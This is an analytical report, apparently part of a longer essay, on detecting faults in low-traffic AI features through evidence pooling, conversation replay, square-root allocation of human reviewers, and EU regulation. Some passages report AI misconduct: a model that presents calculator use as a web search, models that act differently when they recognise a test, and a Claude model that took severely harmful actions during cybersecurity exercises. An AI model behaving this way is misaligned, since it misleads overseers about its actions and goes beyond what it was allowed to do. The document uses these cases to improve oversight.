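### Borrowing evidence from larger features

Features that run on the same model share its faults, so tests of a large feature are also evidence about a small one. A simple way to combine the evidence is to estimate the small feature's failure rate as

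(x + κμ)/(n + κ),

where x is the number of failures in n probes of the small feature and μ is the average failure rate in the larger ones. The weight κ is the number of probes that the larger features' record is worth. Xun and colleagues use an average of this form to rank samplers that have produced few examples. They set κ by comparing how much results vary within one sampler with how much they vary between samplers. By the same logic, κ should be large if a company's features have similar failure rates and small if they differ widely.

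Suppose the larger features fail once in 100,000 interactions and κ is 10,000. If 1,000 probes of the small feature find no failures, its estimated failure rate is 0.1/11,000, or about 1 in 110,000. On their own, the 1,000 probes would exclude only failure rates above 0.3 percent.

This works well if the small feature's only faults are in the shared model. But suppose a mistake in its instructions makes it fail once in 1,000 interactions. If the probes find one failure, the expected number, the larger features' good record lowers the estimate to 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. There is also a 37 percent chance that the probes find none, in which case the estimate is again 1 in 110,000 and the mistake stays hidden.

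Real differences between features can be at least that large. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality mentioned goblins about 27 times as often as the product did on average, so an estimate based mainly on ChatGPT as a whole would have been far too low. Even rewording a request can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the target. When they asked Qwen2.5-7B for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 5,000, but it rose to 45 percent with the riskiest of the 25 rewrites. A feature's system prompt usually changes much more of the model's input than a rewrite like that does.

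An operator can check whether it is reasonable to pool a small feature's record with those of larger features by sending the same prompts to the small feature and to the model without that feature's instructions and tools. If the failure rates differ clearly, the operator should give the larger features' record little weight. But this comparison can't show whether the small feature's users ask different questions. A general assistant may have an excellent record because few of its users ask about drug doses, which could be the main subject of a hospital's version.

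### Replaying real conversations

Real conversations are a better source of test prompts than guesses about what users might ask. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replayed real conversations by having the new model rewrite the last answer in each. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how an automated audit checks the rewritten answers for new kinds of misbehavior, while AI graders count the known kinds to forecast how common they will be after release. The same graders then measure real traffic to check the forecast.

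OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested replay on about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, covering August 2025 to March 2026. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. The rates it predicted were off by a median factor of 1.5.

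The method did less well against the simple assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehavior but no better overall, partly because many rates had hardly moved. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test system and the real product, and engineers can probably reduce those differences.

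Replayed conversations also look less like tests, which matters because models may behave differently when they recognize one.

Replay can help a small feature only if the operator uses that feature's own conversations. The ChatGPT sample left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, and a random sample of the whole product would contain very few conversations from any small feature. A feature with 1,000 interactions a day collects 30,000 conversations in a month, enough to test a new model for 1-in-10,000 failures before switching to it. Collecting enough conversations to test for rarer failures takes much longer. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and this feature would take 200 days to handle that many.

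A new feature has no conversations to replay, and an operator may not have the right to keep conversations from an existing feature. Public data can partly fill the gap. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. That is surprisingly good for such old conversations, but both sets came from general-purpose chatbots, and nobody has shown that WildChat would predict failures in a hospital assistant or a role-playing persona.

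Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tools may change files or send messages. In a test on 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI employees, another model imitated the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original record, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only connections, an AI judge did no better than chance at telling the imitation from the real thing. Imitating the tools avoids the danger of testing with live ones, but an imitation of a correctly working tool won't reveal a bug in the real one.

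Each replay also tests only the next response. The earlier part of the conversation comes from the old model, so the test might miss a new model's tendency to draw people into delusions gradually. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were predicting overall rates, and such simulations could still miss a fault that takes weeks to develop.

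### Situations nobody thought to test

More probes won't help if none of them resembles the situation in which the fault occurs. Google's engineers warn that artificial traffic can imitate only a small part of what users do, even for a fairly simple service. A chatbot accepts almost any text, and its behavior may depend on everything said earlier in the conversation. If a fault's trigger is ten times rarer among the probes than among real messages, the operator needs 300,000 probes instead of 30,000.

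Tests can also measure the wrong thing. After the infrastructure bugs of 2025, Anthropic said its evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes (quoted by Willison). A test that grades only the final result would miss errors that frustrate people along the way.

Direct testing depends heavily on choosing the right situations, as the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations show. In September 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate them". The company had never run a test in which a security exercise gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and could not be solved using only the permitted targets.

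When Anthropic later built such an exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. At that rate, three trials would have had a 99 percent chance of revealing the problem. The rate on real systems may differ, because the exercise was a simulation and the models acted only after saying they believed it was one. But a shortage of trials clearly wasn't the main reason the company missed the behavior.

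Anthropic has since added this kind of exercise to its pre-release tests, and is adapting others to cover impossible tasks, several agents working together and sessions with thousands of steps. It expects that gaps remain, and says that designing tests that represent real use is an open research problem.

Known failures are a good source of new tests. After incidents with a model that worked for long periods on its own, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into evaluations. Improving the model's results on these evaluations also made it behave more safely in real use. A little-used feature produces few incidents to turn into tests, but its operator can borrow tests from larger products. A company can run a test written for a failure in one feature on all its other features the same day, including those with hardly any users.

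## How to divide oversight between high-traffic and low-traffic features

A company has a limited number of people to review what its software flags, and the best way to divide their time among features depends on what the company wants to achieve. Dividing it to estimate the overall failure rate accurately can leave a fault in a little-used feature hidden for years, while dividing it to find faults sooner in every feature can let too much harm build up in the most popular product.

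### What the reviews are for

Suppose a company has three features, with 1,000,000, 10,000 and 100 interactions a day, and its reviewers can read 11,100 interactions a day. The features are equally likely to have a fault, the harm is equally serious in each, and reviewers recognize every harmful interaction they read.

If the company wants to know how often its products fail overall, it should review features in proportion to their traffic. The overall failure rate is the average of the features' failure rates, weighted by each feature's share of traffic, W. The variance of the estimate is the sum of W²σ²/m over all features, where m is the number of reviews a feature gets and σ is the standard deviation of a single result. Neyman allocation minimizes this variance by making m proportional to Wσ, so when σ is the same for every feature, reviews should be proportional to traffic. Lohr's *Random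 Selection and Democracy in Athens and Asimov* gives the example of a survey of retail sales in Phoenix, which might sample stores like Walmart more heavily than boutiques because they contribute much more to the total. Under this method, the company's smallest feature gets about one review a day.

The average wait for the first recognized failure is 1/(pmr), which depends on the number of reviews but not on traffic, λ. If failure rates are equal, the company gets the shortest total wait by giving every feature the same number of reviews. An even split would be 3,700 each, but the smallest feature has only 100 interactions to read, so the other two get 5,500 each.

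To minimize harm before detection, the company has to weigh the wait against the harm done each day. Let q be the probability that a feature has a fault, and h the severity of one harmful interaction. A faulty feature does λph of harm a day for an average of 1/(pmr) days, so its expected harm is

qλh/(mr).

The failure rate cancels out, which is convenient because nobody knows the failure rate of an undiscovered fault. One more review a day lowers the expected harm by about qλh/(m²r). At the best division, this saving is the same for every feature, because otherwise the company could do better by moving a review to where it saves more. With equal recall, m² must therefore be proportional to qλh, and m to its square root:

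m ∝ √(qλh).

In the example, the square roots of the traffic figures are 1,000, 100 and 10, so the features get 10,000, 1,000 and 100 reviews. For the table, we assume that each feature has a fault that makes 1 interaction in 1,000 harmful.

| | Proportional to traffic | Equal, up to full review | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews per day, largest feature | 10,989 | 5,500 | 10,000 |
| Reviews per day, middle feature | 110 | 5,500 | 1,000 |
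| Reviews per day, smallest feature | 1.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Average wait, largest feature | 0.09 days | 0.18 days | 0.1 days |
| Average wait, middle feature | 9.1 days | 0.18 days | 1 day |
| Average wait, smallest feature | 910 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Expected harmful interactions, all three | 273 | 185 | 111 |

The square-root rule gives the largest feature about 1,000 fewer reviews a day than proportional review does, and it cuts total harm by more than half. The largest feature's wait grows by about 15 minutes, while the smallest feature's falls from two and a half years to ten days.

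The company can't review more interactions than a feature has. If it doubled its reviewers, the smallest feature would still get 100 reviews a day, and the other two would split the remaining 22,100 in the same ten-to-one ratio.

A company that uses the square-root rule can still estimate its overall failure rate, but Lohr warns that the estimate can be badly biased unless the company corrects for the uneven sampling. For example, if the smallest feature failed in a tenth of its interactions and the others never failed, the company would find failures in 0.09 percent of all reviews, while the true overall rate would be about 0.001 percent. With the correction, the margin of error is only about 4 percent wider than under proportional review, assuming equal variances.

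### A company with many small features

The savings come with a bigger drawback when there are many features. In the earlier illustration, 1,000 features share 1 million interactions a day in proportion to 1/rank. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of those interactions a day and every feature has its own fault. The expected number of harmful interactions before detection is about 51,000 under the square-root rule, compared with 100,000 under either proportional or equal review.

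But the flagship's reviews fall from 1,336 a day to 162, so a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 interactions takes an average of 62 days to find instead of 7.5. The flagship's expected harm rises from 100 harmful interactions to 826. Total expected harm across the company still falls because the other features improve by more, but executives may find that hard to explain to the flagship's users.

The least-used feature doesn't gain much either. Its reviews increase from about one a day to five, which shortens the expected wait from 20 years to a little over five years. Moving reviewers around can't make random review fast in a feature with 134 interactions a day when so many other features also need attention. Synthetic probes are a better option for features that small.

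### The same formula in airport screening

The square root also appears in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, a 2009 *PNAS* paper by William Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. Press imagines a population that contains exactly one dangerous person, the malfeasor. The authorities know how likely each person is to be the malfeasor. They choose people at random for extra screening and may choose the same person more than once, as can happen to someone who passes through several airport checkpoints.

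If person j is the wrongdoer with probability pⱼ and screeners choose that person for each check with probability qⱼ, finding the wrongdoer takes Σ pⱼ/qⱼ checks on average. These letters follow Press's notation in this section only. Press finds that this average is smallest when qⱼ is proportional to the square root of pⱼ. Choosing people in direct proportion to suspicion, which he calls strong profiling, takes as many checks on average as ignoring suspicion altogether. Schneier (2009) quotes him in *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening* as saying that strong profiling "keeps retesting the same innocent individuals."

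For example, suppose there are 10,000 people, and 100 of them together account for half of the probability. Strong profiling and uniform screening both take 10,000 checks on average, while square-root sampling takes about 6,000. An authority that could check everyone once, in order of suspicion, would need only about 2,550. Press considers that option but assumes that practical, moral or other reasons rule it out.

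A similar sum applies to the company with 1,000 features, which is why proportional and equal review did equally badly there. But the reason for using a square root is different. Rechecking an innocent traveler reveals nothing new, whereas each review of a feature normally covers a new interaction and adds evidence. The company should still limit reviews of its flagship because of diminishing returns. Going from 10 reviews a day to 20 halves a feature's expected harm. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 also halves it, but takes a thousand times as many extra reviews.

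Press's population also contains only one malfeasor, and the search ends when somebody finds that person. A company may have many faults or none, and each causes harm until reviewers find it. His result therefore supports the algebra but doesn't show that a company should weigh harms this way.

In one of his extensions, screeners sometimes fail to recognize the malfeasor, so they should check people more often where recognition is less likely. The same applies to features, because the full rule makes m proportional to √(qλh/r), which rises as the recognition rate r falls. If reviewers recognize 90 percent of harmful answers in English but only 10 percent in a language they read poorly, the feature in that language needs three times as many reviews for the same traffic. A company under pressure to show results would be tempted instead to review where faults are easiest to see.

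### Costs, guesses and shared faults

The rule doesn't account for how long each review takes, but reading an agent's long log can take an hour and a short chat only a minute. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants singled out lengthy agent tasks as a resource problem. If one review takes time c, m should be proportional to √(qλh/c). An agent whose logs take 60 times as long to read would get about an eighth as many reviews as an equally risky chatbot, but those reviews would take almost eight times as long in total.

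Setting up and maintaining monitoring takes a fixed amount of time for each feature. Suppose that in the first example it takes as much time as 200 reviews a day per feature. Leaving the smallest of the three features unmonitored would then prevent about four harmful interactions in total, because reviewers would have more time for the other two. However, a fault in the unmonitored feature would cause a harmful interaction every ten days for as long as it lasted. Leaving the feature unmonitored would therefore reduce harm only if the feature were shut down within about six weeks or someone found the fault another way.

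That conclusion doesn't apply to a company with 1,000 features. The same overhead per feature would come to 200,000 reviews a day, 20 times what its reviewers can read. The company would have to share one monitoring setup among many similar features or rely on periodic tests. Either way, it would have to accept that some faults will go undetected.

The company also has to guess q and h, but taking a square root reduces the effect of bad guesses. If two features are equally risky but the company thinks one is four times as risky as the other, it will divide its reviews two to one, and the expected harm will be 12.5 percent above the minimum. A hundredfold error triples the expected harm. Errors that large are quite possible for severity, because it is hard to say how many wrong answers about a film's release date are as bad as one wrong answer about a drug dose.

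Estimates of q can improve as reviews come in. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its largest feature has a 1-in-10,000 fault. At 10,000 reviews a day, three days without a failure reduce that chance to about 0.6 percent. The company could then move some of those reviewers to other features until somebody changes the model or the instructions. It couldn't use this information if it kept the division fixed. It should still keep some reviewers on the largest feature in case users start asking for something new.

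If a fault in a shared model makes every feature fail at the same rate, any review can reveal it, and the expected time to find it is the same however the company divides its reviewers. Reviewing small features then doesn't delay finding shared faults, and it helps find local ones. But a shared fault may appear mainly in the flagship, perhaps because only its users have very long conversations. In that case, the square-root rule would lengthen the expected time by about a tenth in the three-feature company and make it eight times as long in the company with 1,000 features.

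Trials need much more review than their traffic suggests, because a fault missed in a trial reaches every user after launch. Suppose the feature with 100 interactions a day is a 90-day trial of something the company plans to launch at a million a day. Under proportional review, reviewers have a 9 percent chance of finding a 1-in-1,000 fault during the trial. Reading all 9,000 interactions raises that chance above 99.9 percent, and takes fewer reviews over the three months than the largest feature gets in a day. Microsoft's test of Sydney in India could have given an early warning, but only if the company had connected the complaints with the product it was about to launch.

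### The case for concentrating on large products

There are good reasons to put almost all oversight into the most popular products. In the first example, one feature has 99 percent of the traffic. A 1-in-1,000 fault in that feature causes 1,000 harmful interactions a day, as many as the same fault in the smallest feature would cause in 27 years. Use of apps in custom GPT stores is also heavily concentrated, so protecting only the users of the most popular ones would protect most people from most harm.

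Some harms also grow faster than the number of people exposed. A chatbot with 300 users that gives wrong information about an election may mislead 300 people, but one with 100 million users could change the outcome of the election. This is one reason governments give extra duties to very large services.

Large products have also had too little attention, as OpenAI's delay in measuring delusions among ChatGPT users shows. An employee who spent the spring of 2025 checking obscure custom GPTs would almost certainly have done more good by reading a random sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Harm that builds up gradually is hard to recognize and takes skilled people a long time to investigate, so a company could easily justify assigning all of its best reviewers to one product.

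Problems in low-traffic features also often end without dedicated review. Many of these features are shut down before they do much damage, and some of their faults come from a shared model that reviewers are already examining elsewhere.

Most of this is right, and the square-root rule reflects much of it. In the three-feature company, the rule gives 90 percent of reviews to the largest feature, so the disagreement is about the remaining 10 percent. In a company with many features, the disagreement is about a much larger share of reviews. Executives who worry about an election or a wave of delusions could reasonably give the flagship a higher value of h than the simplest version of the rule does.

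But severity can also be a reason to review a small feature more. Suppose the middle feature in the example gives medical advice, and each failure does 100 times as much harm as a failure in either of the other two. It should then get as many reviews as the largest feature, about 5,500 a day, although it has a hundredth of the traffic. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who said that knowing whether the users are children, doctors or people in elder care "changes the stakes". An argument for concentrating on large products is incomplete if it considers only the number of interactions.

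A separate objection to proportional review is that it is unfair, even when every harm is equally severe. It gives each interaction the same chance of being read, but in the example, users of the smallest feature would face 91 expected harmful interactions, the same number as the flagship's far larger user base. The average user of the smallest feature would therefore face more harm. Someone who thinks a company owes each user a similar level of protection would object to this, though someone who cares only about total harm would not.

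A company could limit the average time it takes to find a fault in each feature. To find a 1-in-1,000 fault within an average of 30 days, reviewers need to read about 33 of a feature's interactions a day. For the smallest of the three features, that is 0.3 percent of the company's reviews, so the company has little excuse not to do it. With 1,000 features, meeting the same limit would take more than three times as many reviewers as the company has. It could meet the limit only by using software to read most of the conversations or by testing the features directly.

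### Policies a company could adopt

A minimum test for every feature is the easiest policy to defend. If software sends 300 representative probes to each feature, it has a 95 percent chance of triggering any given fault that affects 1 in 100 interactions at least once. For 1,000 features, that is 300,000 probes, which take a little over eight hours at ten a second. A judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers would produce about 3,000 false alarms, so it would be worth running a second automated check on the flagged answers before anyone reads them.

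The test would miss most rare faults. It could also become useless if teams adjusted their features to pass it. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned this danger as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people are under pressure to meet it. Changing some of the probes each time would help, as would drawing probes from the feature's own conversations where the company has permission.

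Above that minimum, a company could sort features into tiers by the harm they can do. It's better to base the tiers on what a feature can do than on its intended users, because companies often don't know who their users are. Rao and colleagues list the lack of insight into users' characteristics as a gap in current monitoring. An assistant that can send money or change a medical record would go into the highest tier even if it had only ten users. The company would also have to update the tiers as features change. For example, a trivia game would move up if someone added a payment tool to it.

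Tiers would also help settle a question the workshops left open, which is when an AI feature inside a commercial product is such a marginal change that it needs no monitoring. A button that suggests a title for a document probably needs none. Low usage isn't enough on its own to exempt a feature, because it doesn't measure how a failure would affect the people who do use it.

Launch conditions could keep a feature from launching until it has working logs, a way for users to report problems, and a result from the minimum test. The reporting condition would have helped the people who couldn't report Meta's AI-run profiles. Workshop participants told NIST that they had difficulty making sure they could monitor new features before adopting them, because vendors released them so quickly. Customers could therefore set similar conditions before switching on a vendor's new feature.

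A company can also set conditions for expanding a trial. For instance, it could require 3,000 reviews without a harmful interaction, which rules out failure rates above 1 in 1,000 if reviewers recognize every failure. A trial with 100 interactions a day would reach that number in a month. However, a 1-in-10,000 fault could still reach the public, so a feature that can do serious harm needs a stricter requirement.

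The main drawback of such conditions is paperwork. One participant complained that an organization can take months to approve even studies that are exempt from human-subjects rules. If a small experiment had to go through the same process as a flagship product, teams might avoid registering it, and the company would know even less about its small features. For low-risk features, the conditions should be light enough to meet in a day.

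Every feature should also have a named owner, a person or team with the authority to change it or turn it off. Workshop participants asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" A company should know the answer before anyone finds a problem. Naming an owner takes little effort, but people change jobs, and the register of owners can go out of date. A company could ask owners to confirm every six months that they are still responsible, and suspend any feature for which nobody answers.

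A company that lacks the resources to oversee a feature can close it. This is usually the right choice for an abandoned experiment. The decision is much harder for the only version of a product in a minority language, because its users may have to turn to something that works worse for them or that nobody monitors. Moving the feature's useful parts into a larger product may serve them better. The company should keep whatever logs and complaints it is allowed to, since closing a feature doesn't undo the harm it may already have caused.

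### Laws that count users

Lawmakers face the same choice between size and risk. The European Union's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on the largest online platforms and search engines. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the text, which applies these duties to services that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, once the European Commission has designated them. The Commission must adjust the number if the population changes by at least 5 percent.

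On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks, including those to minors, mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. It will also face independent audits and have to give approved researchers access to data, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

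It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT this covers. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU, three and a half times the threshold. But many conversations don't involve a web search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine write that nobody knows whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately. They see a case for including it anyway, because OpenAI must also assess the risks from "related systems".

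The threshold applies to a whole service, not to each feature. A little-used part of ChatGPT could therefore come under the DSA's strictest duties, while a separate chatbot with the same fault and as few users would not. Even within ChatGPT, a risk assessment could concentrate on the most popular functions. Giving outside researchers access may do more for small features, because researchers can ask about risks the company has not thought to examine. They would first have to know the feature exists, though.

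Counting users lets a regulator concentrate on a few dozen companies, and a number is easier to check than a claim about risk. Services also have to publish their user numbers and, according to the European Commission's *DSA* page, update them at least every six months. A similar requirement for individual features would supply the traffic figures missing from almost every case of slow detection.

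Lawmakers knew that the threshold of 45 million users might prove wrong. According to a European Commission report, they asked for an early review so that they could change it if necessary. The law set a deadline of 17 November 2025 (European Commission, 2025), and the threshold was still 45 million when ChatGPT crossed it. Lowering it would bring in more medium-sized services, but no plausible user threshold would reach a chatbot with 300 users.

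### Laws that look at the use

The EU's AI Act takes the other approach. It requires companies to monitor "high-risk" AI systems after they go on sale, and a system's risk level depends mainly on its purpose, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* contains no minimum number of users, so a hiring tool that handles 100 applications a day is covered as much as one that handles a million. Providers must actively and systematically collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in a way that is proportionate to the technology and its risks.

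These monitoring duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Under the new timetable in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

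The amendments also weakened the instructions for monitoring plans. The original text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* shows beside the new one, required the Commission to adopt detailed binding provisions with a template. The Commission now only has to issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply to companies.

Under proportionality, a provider might reasonably monitor a dangerous tool closely despite its low traffic, or might argue that a tool with few users poses little risk and needs little monitoring. Article 72 doesn't set a sampling rate or a maximum time for finding a fault. Until the guidance appears, a company's monitoring plan could be complete and still take years to detect a problem in its least-used product.

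Classification by purpose also leaves out many assistants. The Digital Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component, which is one of the routes into the high-risk category for AI inside regulated products. Systems meant only for user assistance, convenience or efficiency no longer count as safety components, and the provider determines the intended purpose. This spares companies much needless work on harmless features. But an assistant built for convenience can still give dangerous advice, and the number of people it harms wouldn't change its status under this definition.

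Neither the DSA nor the AI Act would necessarily have applied to the best-documented little-used features. Sydney's early test took place in India, and conversation with an invented character, as on Meta's profiles, is not normally a high-risk use. A companion chatbot with 40 million monthly users in the EU would also be too small for the DSA's strictest duties and usually outside the AI Act's high-risk category.

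For a few kinds of severe harm, the EU now applies the same rules to AI systems regardless of how many users they have or whether they are classed as high-risk. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems whose providers lack adequate safeguards if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Adequate safeguards include correcting misuse that the provider observes or others report.
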